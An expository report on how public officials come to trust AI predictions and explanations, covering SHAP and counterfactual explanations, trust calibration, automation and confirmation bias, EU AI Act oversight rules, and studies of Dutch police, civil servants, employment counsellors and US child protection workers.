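# Public officials' trust in AI explanations: how it forms, when it is calibrated, and how to measure it with ratings and comparative choices

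## Explanations, trust and calibration in government work

Public authorities use machine-learning models to predict, for example, which jobseekers will struggle to find work and which homes contain lead hazards. In most of these uses, an official reads the prediction and decides whether to act on it. "Official" here means any public employee who uses AI output in a decision, such as a caseworker, police officer or policymaker. Increasingly, the prediction comes with an explanation, which is information meant to convey why the model produced it.

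Showing officials what drove an AI prediction is meant to help them follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Whether it does so has to be tested empirically, which is difficult partly because "trust" can mean an attitude or an action, and can refer to a whole system or to one line on a screen.

### A prediction in an employment office

Employment services around the world profile jobseekers to direct help to people at risk of long-term unemployment, as *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) notes. German law defines long-term unemployment as a year or more without work, and about 15% of the cases in that paper's data met this definition. Offices use the scores differently. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) reports that the Flemish service used them only to help caseworkers and line managers decide whom to contact first. Portugal's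 employment agency uses its system to allocate resources to people at risk, according to *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022).

In an invented case similar to these, a man of 54 registers at a public employment office after losing a warehouse job. The counsellor enters his details, and her screen shows a 71% chance that he will still be out of work in a year, with the label "high risk". She has a few places left on an intensive programme of coaching and training, and must decide whether to give him one. If she follows a wrong prediction, she gives the place to someone who would have found a job anyway, but rejecting a correct one leaves a man who needed help without it.

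*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) reports a field experiment that ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors assessed each new registrant's risk of long-term unemployment with software that gave them a raw score and a rating of low, medium or high. The software explained each rating with six features: the six that had raised the risk most for a high rating, the six that had lowered it most for a low rating, and three of each for a medium rating. A counsellor looking at a high rating therefore saw only reasons for it. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes the same display.

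### Four explanations of one prediction

Software could explain the 71% to the counsellor in quite different ways.

| Type of explanation | What the counsellor reads |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average risk: 15%. Unemployed for 14 of the last 36 months: +24 points. Age 54: +15. No vocational qualification: +10. Last job in warehousing: +9. Few vacancies in the district: +4. Forklift licence: −6. Result: 71%. |
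| Counterfactual | With 5 months of unemployment in the last 36 instead of 14, the rating would be "medium". |
| Similar past cases | Of the ten most similar jobseekers on record, seven were still out of work after a year. |
| Text from a language model | "This jobseeker faces a high risk because of his age, his repeated spells out of work and his outdated skills." |

A feature attribution lists the inputs that raised or lowered a prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on the game theory problem of dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the 56-point gap between this man's predicted risk and the average. Each input's share is the estimated change in the prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over the different orders in which the inputs could become known. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of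 the case, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in a case for the prediction to change, and the software usually looks for the smallest such change. Nobody may be able to make that change; "If he were 41" might be just as valid for the warehouse worker. A counterfactual also does not describe the labour market. One that named a welding certificate would show that the certificate lowers the score, but not whether it gets anyone a job.

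Explanations by example show similar people instead of inputs, so their value depends on how similarity is measured. A search that matches on age and occupation may return ten men whom the model would have scored quite differently from the man whose score is being explained.

Language models are the newest source of explanations. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, survey techniques that use language models to explain the output of other models. The sentence on the counsellor's screen reads well and gives a plausible reason, "outdated skills", but if the prediction model has no input for how current a person's skills are, that reason cannot have affected the prediction.

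The problem is not limited to blatant cases like that last example. All four explanations are post-hoc, meaning that software produces them after training, from a model that nobody can read directly. Such models are often too complex to explain completely, so the explanation is typically an approximation. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) describes fidelity to the model as a key challenge. Even a faithful explanation can mislead. Suppose the model treats age as a risk only in districts with few vacancies. The entry "Age 54: +15" is then correct for this man, but a counsellor who concludes that the model treats age as a risk in every district would be wrong.

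Ease of reading is separate from fidelity, so an explanation can describe a model accurately and still be hard to understand. Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example from police departments, where models flag officers at risk of an adverse incident such as unjustified use of force. A senior officer can interpret "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data", even if that is exactly what the model uses.

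Developers can avoid the approximation by building a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted inputs. Such a model needs carefully prepared inputs, which Amarasinghe and colleagues expect to be hard to produce from the mixed records that government agencies hold. Mumuni and Mumuni also point out that when inputs overlap, as age and work history do, the weights no longer adequately show what each one contributes.

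### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on older kinds of automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed work on autopilots, ship navigation, industrial controllers and similar machinery, which people had sometimes trusted too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefits of automation.

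Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is still the most common definition in research on trust in AI. The counsellor's situation fits the definition because she cannot know how the man's next year will go and she answers for the decision, though he has far more to lose than she does.

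Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system feed the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action, as when a person trusts a tool but lacks the time to use it. A person may also follow a tool without much trust because the workload leaves no alternative. So when the counsellor gives the man a place, her decision alone does not show whether she trusted the prediction. She may have reached the same view before she saw it. Scharowski and colleagues therefore hold that a study that measures only reliance has not measured trust.

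A system's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that justify trusting it, above all how well it does its job. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers use the word for both an objective attribute of a system and a user's impression of that attribute. Using "trustworthiness" only for the attribute and "perceived trustworthiness" for the impression avoids much confusion.

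In Lee and See's scheme, people form that impression from three kinds of information: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). In the employment office, performance would be the share of past high-risk ratings that proved right, and purpose might be a policy of steering scarce places to those who need them most. The feature attribution on the counsellor's screen gives information about process. Lee and See expect operators to trust automation whose workings they can understand and which seems suited to the task. A clear explanation could therefore raise the counsellor's trust without giving her any idea how often the model is right.

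A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's actual capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, which can lead people to follow wrong advice (overreliance). Too little trust can lead them to reject correct advice (underreliance). More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself. Scharowski and colleagues stress that distrust of an untrustworthy system is warranted, a point researchers tend to neglect.

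Trust can match a system's accuracy on average and still be too high or too low for particular groups. Suppose that high-risk ratings prove right for 8 in 10 jobseekers with a long employment record and for 4 in 10 recent arrivals in the country with hardly any record, and that three-quarters of the ratings concern people with long records. Overall, the ratings are right 7 times in 10. A counsellor who has 70% confidence in every rating is correct on average, but trusts the ratings too much for recent arrivals and too little for everyone else. Lee and See describe two properties that this counsellor's trust lacks. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular situation. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, so a counsellor who was only very slightly warier of the ratings for recent arrivals would have poor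 resolution. Calibrated trust in the demanding sense is higher where the system is right and lower where it is wrong. Measuring it requires records of outcomes and some simple formulas.

### The explanation, the recommendation and the system

The counsellor can trust the explanation, the recommendation about this man, or the system as a whole, and her trust in one can change without the others changing. Suppose she sees the entry "Unemployed for 14 of the last 36 months" and knows from talking to him that he spent nine of those months nursing his mother, which the records count as unemployment. She has good reason to believe the explanation because it shows her what the model used, and seeing this makes her trust the recommendation less. Her opinion of the system may not change if she thinks such recording errors are rare.

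Conversely, she might agree that the man's risk is high because he mentioned a back injury that isn't in the data, but find the listed reasons unconvincing. A colleague might have confidence in the system because it has worked well for the office for two years, and never open the explanation.

Each kind of trust also has its own standard. An explanation deserves trust if it describes the model faithfully, a recommendation if it is right for the person concerned, and a system if its record is good. Lee and See report, from research on trust between people, that general and specific trust do not seem to be reliably linked. If the same holds for software, a counsellor's agreement with the statement "I trust the AI" is weak evidence of how she will treat the next case, or of whether the explanation influenced her answer.

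### Adopting a model and acting on a case

Amarasinghe and colleagues, drawing on more than a hundred applied projects, identify five uses for explanations in public policy. Developers use them to find errors in a model, and people affected by a decision use them to contest it or to learn what they could change. Officials use them for the other three: deciding whether a model is fit to adopt, whether to act on a given prediction, and which kind of help to offer. They therefore describe two forms of trust. High-level decision-makers need to trust a model enough to bring it into the process, and people who act on single cases, such as employment counsellors, need to trust individual predictions.

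The director of the employment office wants to know what the model does in general, which calls for a global explanation, such as a summary of the patterns that go with high scores. The counsellor needs a local explanation, which covers the man in front of her. The appropriate amount of trust can differ sharply between the two levels. Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrate this with inspections for lead in homes. If 5% of households have a lead hazard and 30% of the model's picks are right, the model finds hazards at six times the rate of random inspection but is still wrong about 70% of the homes it selects. A director would be right to adopt the model, but an inspector would also be right to doubt any single selection and to check the explanation for signs that the model has relied on something irrelevant. The director would be wrong to read the resulting overrides as hostility to the system.

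An explanation can also mislead a counsellor about which kind of help to choose. The attribution for the warehouse worker includes "No vocational qualification: +10", which might lead the counsellor to send him on a course. But the +10 reflects only that people without qualifications tend to stay unemployed for longer. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* objects that nobody has made a substantive case for treating predictions of long-term unemployment as reliable estimates of how well labour-market programmes work. Even if the counsellor's trust in the prediction is perfectly calibrated, the course might not help him.

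Amarasinghe and colleagues found in 2020 that no well-designed study with users had validated explanations for any of the five purposes. Much of the work had tested explanations on benchmark data with online workers. They urged researchers to use real policy problems, real data and the officials who would act on the output, and to measure whether outcomes improve rather than what users think of the explanations. They also cautioned that trust also depends on the stability of a model's predictions, users' training and their involvement in building the model.

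### Over-reliance in the EU AI Act

Governments have a practical interest in this because they usually present the official as the safeguard against the model's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act writes that role into law and places special duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May 2026, set out which systems qualify. The draft counts employment and training services among essential public services, and treats systems that assess eligibility for them as high-risk, including ones that rank applicants when resources are short. The invented system would probably qualify under the draft, since its score influences who gets a scarce place. The draft also covers software that matches jobseekers to vacancies, and notes that agency caseworkers "may rely heavily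 on the system to manage large volumes of applications". Having a human in the loop does not change a system's classification.

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. Providers must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text consolidated at 27 July 2026). Overseers must also be able to keep in mind that people may follow the system automatically or too readily, which the Act calls automation bias. The article treats calibration unevenly, because it names overreliance but has no equivalent provision on underreliance. Understanding what a system does well still gives an official some protection against underreliance.

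Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since a counsellor who understands the bias may still have only ten minutes per jobseeker. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

These duties do not apply yet because the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the group of high-risk systems that includes those for employment and public services. If a system intended for public authorities is already in use before that date, its provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless significant changes to its design make the duties apply sooner.

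## How officials weigh an AI explanation against their own judgement

The AI Act's rules on human oversight depend on officials noticing when a prediction is wrong. But the counsellor does not yet know the outcome when she makes her decision, so she can check the prediction mainly against her own opinion of the warehouse worker.

### From first impression to final decision

Suppose an official talks to a man for fifteen minutes before opening the risk screen, and would put his risk at 40%. The screen shows 71%. She notices the gap, reads the list of factors to see where it comes from, and then keeps the "high risk" rating or changes it. If she had expected 70%, she might not have read the list at all. If she had opened the screen before meeting him, she would have had no independent opinion to compare it with.

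Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, describe this kind of revision as a weighted average:

new estimate = λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × AI estimate

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, where the counsellor adopts the model's 71%, to 1, where she ignores it. With a λ of 0.7, she moves from 40% to about 49%. An ideal reasoner would set λ by relative precision, so it would be high if her own estimates were usually much better than the model's. In practice, the counsellor is unlikely to know how precise the model is.

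Under the formula, a counsellor whose own estimate was already 71%, the same as the AI's, ends at 71% whatever weight she uses. Researchers can therefore learn the weight only when the official and the AI disagree, and only if they know what the official thought beforehand.

Ideally, the explanation helps the counsellor decide how much weight to give the prediction in this particular case. The miscounted nursing months are a reason to give it less weight, while a fact she had missed would be a reason to give it more. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, by Charles Wan and colleagues, proposes that an explanation can also distract her. She has beliefs about what causes long-term unemployment, and she attributes such beliefs to the model. If an explanation shows her an apparent belief of the model's that contradicts her own, it can draw her attention to that one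 disagreement and away from the rest of the case. Wan and colleagues argue that a general feeling of trust is too stable to explain why the same person accepts one prediction and rejects the next.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias, the over-reliance named in the AI Act, includes a tendency to discount information that contradicts the system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In aviation and monitoring tasks, it has led people to miss problems the system failed to flag and to follow wrong advice. They may think the machine's judgement is better than their own, or want to save effort. The bias also occurs with AI, for example in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

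Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept information that supports an existing belief and discount information that contradicts it. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI when diagnosing their own symptoms, describes how this bias would affect people's response to advice. Advice that agrees with a person's first guess makes them more confident, even if other explanations remain plausible, and they may dismiss advice that disagrees.

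In the formula, automation bias is a λ that is too low in general, while confirmation bias is a λ that rises as the AI's estimate moves away from the official's own. A counsellor with automation bias passes the model's errors on to jobseekers, whereas one with confirmation bias catches some of those errors but keeps all of her own, and becomes more confident in them whenever the model shares them.

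Experiments can separate the two by varying whether the advice fits professional judgement, by attributing identical advice to a machine or a human, or by supplying advice known to be wrong. Few have also varied the explanation.

### Dutch police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested both accounts on serving officials. In May 2021 they sent an online survey through four local departments to about 400 Dutch police officers with street-level experience. The final sample was 124 officers, who completed 294 scenarios in total.

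Each scenario described a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing whose perpetrators had fled. The officer had to choose between two locations to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers knew from interviews with police officers which location officers would usually prefer. Cash machine robbers, for instance, almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the location near the motorway was congruent with professional judgement. The system recommended the congruent or the incongruent location at random, with or without a reason. The reason for the motorway location was that "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway", and the reason for the other was that the suspects could then not escape into the neighbouring town.

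Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on five items, each from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (complete trust). The averages follow, with the number of scenarios in brackets.

| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruent with professional judgement | 4.73 (72) | 4.98 (90) |
| Congruent with professional judgement | 5.26 (56) | 5.25 (76) |

Officers rated their trust in advice 0.38 points higher when it matched their professional judgement than when it went against it (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). This is a moderate effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Even unexplained advice that went against their judgement scored above the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

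Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points (interval −0.13 to 0.40). The effect was not statistically significant, but explanations could still matter as much as congruence, since the upper end of the interval is slightly larger than the estimated effect of congruence. In the raw averages, explanations added 0.25 points for incongruent advice and nothing for congruent advice, as one would expect if reasons mainly help to persuade doubters. However, the test for this difference was also far too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out (estimate −0.26, interval −0.89 to 0.37).

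Officers who saw congruent advice without an explanation also reported more general trust in technology (5.60 out of 7) than those who saw it with one (5.16). This imbalance could have hidden a benefit of explaining congruent advice. The researchers consider it too small to matter much and suggest that the advice itself may have caused it, but it is larger than either of the effects they were estimating.

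The researchers wrote the one-sentence explanations themselves, with the help of police feedback, rather than generating them with a model. A feature attribution with six weighted factors might work quite differently. The researchers checked that officers had noticed the explanations by asking how detailed the recommendation was, but the answers do not show whether anyone understood the recommendation better.

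Each additional point of trust was associated with 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended location. In the fitted model, an officer who rated their trust at 4 had about a 52% chance of following the advice, and one who rated it at 7 had about a 69% chance. Trust itself was not randomised, so these figures do not show that it caused the choice.

The scenarios had no correct answer for where the fictional robbers had gone, so there was no way to tell whether an officer should have trusted the recommendation. The experiment therefore measured the officers' trust but not its calibration, and it cannot show that they were biased.

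Officials can reasonably trust advice more when it matches their own judgement. Suppose an officer picks the better of two locations 70% of the time, and a system does equally well but makes unrelated errors. In 100 cases, both are right 49 times and both are wrong 9 times. When they agree, the system's recommendation is right in 49 of 58 cases, or 84%. When they disagree, it is right in 21 of 42, or 50%. The officer should therefore trust the system a good deal more when they agree, and shows confirmation bias only if the difference in trust is larger than the officer's own record justifies.

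The calculation holds only if the model's errors are unrelated to the officers' errors. A model trained on records of past policing could repeat the officers' mistakes, and agreement between the model and an officer would then be weaker evidence than it looks. Selten and colleagues are right to worry about this case, because an officer who shares the model's error has no reason to override it.

### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

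The police experiment did not vary who gave the advice, so officers who trusted a recommendation might have trusted a colleague's just as much, which would be ordinary deference to advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) varied the source of the advice in three Dutch survey experiments, reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*.

Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score was never the one with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.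 Automation bias would mean that more people followed the score when told it came from an algorithm.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants alike, but the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often. All three groups overwhelmingly preferred the written evaluation, despite the score's claimed accuracy of 95%. This is strong evidence against blind deference in this setting, but weaker evidence about officials at work, because the participants saw the score only once, had no experience of it being right and had nothing to lose. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that the classic findings of automation bias come from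 fields such as aviation, where people use reliable systems every day, and that deference could grow as officials gain experience.

The second and third experiments also tested what the researchers call selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In some versions, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against this teacher and 8.6% followed it against a teacher with a Dutch surname. The difference is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which the researchers had planned in advance. If anything, the difference was larger for the consultants (12.9% for the Moroccan surname and 6.2% for the Dutch one) than for the algorithm (11.6% and 10.6%).

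The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan surname in 5.0% of cases and against the Dutch teacher in 8.3%. The timing probably matters, because the survey went out a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm, with nationality as a predictor, to flag applications for extra checks. Officials reviewed the flagged cases by hand, but the data protection authority found that their investigations were discriminatory too. The tax authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

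When asked for an example of algorithms in government, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who did not know that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was small and not significant (6.9% against 8.8%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore interpret the results as a real reaction to the scandal, but they concede that respondents may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially on a panel with links to the government. Only the first explanation would change how officials treat actual cases, and the survey cannot separate the two.

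Some evidence of selective adherence comes from real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of courts in Kentucky, which in 2011 began to require risk scores in pretrial release decisions. Judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant than a similar score for a black defendant.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also compares human and machine advice, but with people training to be officials. Cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and members of the American public each made an identification, saw a decision aid's output and could then change their answer. The cadets switched much less often than the public. They responded to the aid's stated confidence, but hardly to whether it was an AI or a human analyst. The public's answers did not differ significantly by either factor. Paying attention to stated confidence is sensible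 if it is accurate, so the cadets' behaviour fits neither bias very well.

### When the advice is known to be wrong

To find out whether people rely on advice too much, researchers need cases with a correct answer. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) built 30 such cases from Dutch rules on asylum and residence permits for *Will Algorithms Blind People?* Participants decided each case without an algorithm, with suggestions from business rules, or with suggestions from machine learning. Business rules are if-then instructions written by people, and participants could look up which rules had led to a suggestion. The machine-learning version gave only a suggestion and a percentage for its certainty. In both versions, half of the suggestions were wrong.

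The researchers could not recruit enough immigration officials, so most participants were master's students on programmes that prepare people for government work, and a few were civil servants. The "experienced" participants were mainly international students who had applied for a visa themselves. The average numbers of correct decisions out of 30 were as follows.

| Participants | No algorithm | Machine learning | Business rules |
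|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

A participant who followed every suggestion would have made 15 mistakes. With business rules, participants made 4.2 mistakes on average, so they rejected an average of at least 10.8 of the 15 wrong suggestions. With machine learning, they rejected at least 9.65. Participants clearly did not follow the suggestions blindly, though they did follow some wrong ones.

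Janssen and colleagues conclude that transparent algorithms lead to more correct decisions, but their design supports a weaker claim because the two versions differed in more than their transparency. One displayed rules and the other a certainty percentage, and they went wrong for different reasons. The suggestions helped participants, which is also surprising because a suggestion to grant or refuse that is right half the time contains no information on average. The benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the rules and percentages on the screen or the extra checking that doubtful advice prompts. The researchers also suggest that experience helps people detect wrong suggestions, but experienced participants were 4 points ahead even without an algorithm and about 3 points ahead with one, which shows only that they knew the subject better.

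More recent evidence from working professionals is less reassuring. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for public benefits and have to know the same rules as public officials, though they are not officials themselves. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, while the others saw chatbot-style suggestions that the researchers had set to be between 53% and 100% accurate.

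Suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70% overall, but wrong ones reduced it. On 35 harder questions, the control group got 38% right, caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion got 73%, and those who saw a wrong one got only about 19%. On easy questions, which three-quarters of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it looks very much like automation bias, with many people giving up an answer they would have known.

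The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still answered only 65% of hard questions correctly. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following it about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. Gosciak and colleagues infer that caseworkers differed in their general readiness to agree and could not tell good suggestions from bad. The same person can evidently rely on a chatbot too much and too little within an hour, which is hard to explain by a bias in one direction.

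The strength of officials' prior views may partly explain why these results differ from those of the police study. The officers had firm professional opinions about where robbers go. Only 4% of the caseworkers were very familiar with the content of the questions, so many had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the chatbot's answers.

### What caseworkers do with predictions at work

Interviews and field studies mostly find that officials combine the AI's output with their own judgement. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed frontline officials who used algorithmic tools. They most often combined the tool's output with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. Interviewees may, however, prefer to describe themselves as independent thinkers. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond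 to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, avoided this problem by analysing verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range.

*Routinized Deference* (2025) takes the opposite view of American child protection, arguing that workers under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendation and shift from analysing cases to verifying the output. Its evidence is that the share of investigations confirming maltreatment fell substantially after agencies adopted such tools. This is consistent with deference, but administrative totals do not show what any worker thought before seeing a score.

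In Arni and Körtner's study, 86 caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg forecast how long each new jobseeker would be unemployed. For a random half of the cases, they then saw an algorithm's forecast, without an explanation. About three months later, they gave a new forecast. The analysis covers 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, but both caseworker forecasts are available for only 37% of cases.

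Seeing the algorithm's forecast changed the caseworkers' beliefs only modestly beyond what they learned anyway as time passed. A high λ was reasonable because the algorithm predicted poorly. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were actually unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%. The algorithm could still have helped a little, since both underestimated durations and the caseworkers did so by more (82 days on average, against 65). About 60% of its forecasts were on the correct side of the caseworker's initial forecast.

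The algorithm's forecasts changed caseworkers' behaviour more than their beliefs. Caseworkers arranged early second meetings more often when the algorithm forecast a short spell, and most often when they had also expected one. This resembles confirmation bias, but Arni and Körtner argue that a short forecast on record makes a long spell look like the caseworker's fault, so caseworkers put in extra effort to meet the forecast. Officials may therefore act differently after advice they agree with without any change in their trust.

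A prediction can also help by prompting officials to re-examine the evidence. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether American child protection workers had access to an algorithm when deciding which reports to investigate. Child injuries fell by 29% when workers had access. These workers became better at scrutinising the other information that the algorithm emphasised, rather than deferring to the tool or merely looking for confirmation.

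### When the explanation contradicts the counsellor

Unlike these field studies, the experiment by Wan and colleagues tested an explanation by withholding it from some officials. It took place in the European employment service whose six-factor display resembles the one in the invented case. The researchers randomly assigned six job centres to two groups of three. The 77 counsellors in one group saw only the model's score and rating, while the 79 in the other also saw the SHAP explanation. Counsellors could keep or replace the rating, then stated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had actually become long-term unemployed.

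The researchers first had to find out, without asking anyone, where counsellors and the model disagreed. Using data only from the centres without explanations, they ran two regressions of a type that drops the less important predictors. One predicted the model's rating from the jobseeker's characteristics, and the other predicted whether the counsellor lowered, kept or raised that rating. The model tended to rate graduates as higher risks, other characteristics being equal, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings and seldom raised them. The researchers concluded that counsellors believed a degree protects people from long-term unemployment. They inferred this belief from the group's behaviour, so individual counsellors may not have shared it.

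The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. In some of them, the six listed reasons included college education, which clashed with the officials' beliefs. The researchers could also identify the cases where it would have been listed in the centres without explanations, which let them compare similar cases. Final assessments were less accurate in the centres with explanations than in those without, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not on the list and by 13.9 points when it was.

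The next table divides the cases by what the counsellor did. Each figure is the difference between centres with and without explanations, calculated by adding the relevant coefficients.

| Counsellor's action | College education among the reasons? | Accuracy | Confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high-risk rating | No | −2.4 points | −0.01 |
| Kept the high-risk rating | Yes | −7.3 points | +0.17 |
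| Changed the rating | No | +2.3 points | +0.10 |
| Changed the rating | Yes | −19.2 points | −0.06 |

Most of the damage occurred when counsellors overrode the model. Counsellors who kept the model's rating after seeing college education listed in the explanation were more confident, but no more accurate, than their counterparts who saw no explanation. Those who changed the rating were slightly less confident than their counterparts. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation resolved the first group's confusion and reminded the second group of the conflict.

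In the control centres, where counsellors saw no explanations, changing a high-risk rating was generally associated with accuracy 43 points lower than keeping it. The gap was only 16 points in cases where an explanation would have listed college education, so these counsellors seem to have been fairly selective about which of those ratings they changed. In the centres with explanations, the gap in such cases was 28 points. This fits the idea that seeing the word "college" on the screen drew attention away from other facts about the person, though the researchers did not measure attention directly.

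These last comparisons need some caution. The explanation may have influenced which ratings counsellors chose to change, so the overridden cases may differ between the two sets of centres. Only six centres were randomised, so differences between them could also explain part of the result. The final months of the experiment coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when a degree may have protected people less than it normally does. Wan and colleagues accept that a counsellor's conflicting belief could improve decisions in other circumstances, if it reflects information the model lacks.

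The employment service could not have predicted the outcome, and its counsellors could not learn it afterwards because they received no feedback on whether their assessments had been right.

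## How workplace conditions affect officials' trust

The lack of feedback in that employment service is one of several workplace conditions that affect how officials regard an AI system. Others include training, time, the freedom to overrule the system and the risk of blame for a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and workplace observation, and the most detailed studies took place in child protection offices in the United States.

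### Two child protection offices

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, staff must decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for this since 2016. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be placed outside the home within two years. A call screener takes the report, runs the tool and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

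Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a trial in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and about 170 workers took part in the decisions. The February 2026 version of the paper reports a 21% fall in child injury admissions.

Neither tool gave reasons for its scores, but the conditions around them differed.

| Condition | Allegheny County | Colorado county |
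|---|---|---|
| Overruling a high score | Supervisors must justify in writing any decision to screen out a score of 18 or more | Teams decide freely |
| Monitoring | Monthly meetings discuss how often staff override high scores | Staff face no repercussions for not using the tool |
| Knowledge of the model | Staff get very little information, by design | Staff know the inputs and what the score predicts |
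| Training | Brief instruction in running the tool and viewing the score | Examples of cases that the score alone should not decide |
| Decision | One screener recommends and one supervisor decides | A team of about five must agree |

After about five years with the tool, many of the Allegheny workers still distrusted it. The Colorado teams noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, although nobody required them to consult it. That figure measures use, not trust. The comparison suggests conditions to study, but the two counties differ in too many ways for it to isolate the effect of any one.

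### Who answers for a wrong decision

Officials who expect trouble for overriding a score have a reason to follow it, whatever they think of it. Several Allegheny workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One supervisor described talking a screener through a high score on a minor allegation, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement.

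Supervisors also felt pressure from caseworkers, who have to investigate every family that supervisors screen in. Caseworkers sometimes complained about cases that a supervisor had screened in only because of the score. The supervisor found these decisions hard to explain because the caseworkers could not see the score. The same supervisor screened out a case with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. This kind of accountability raises or lowers reliance on the tool without making anyone trust it more.

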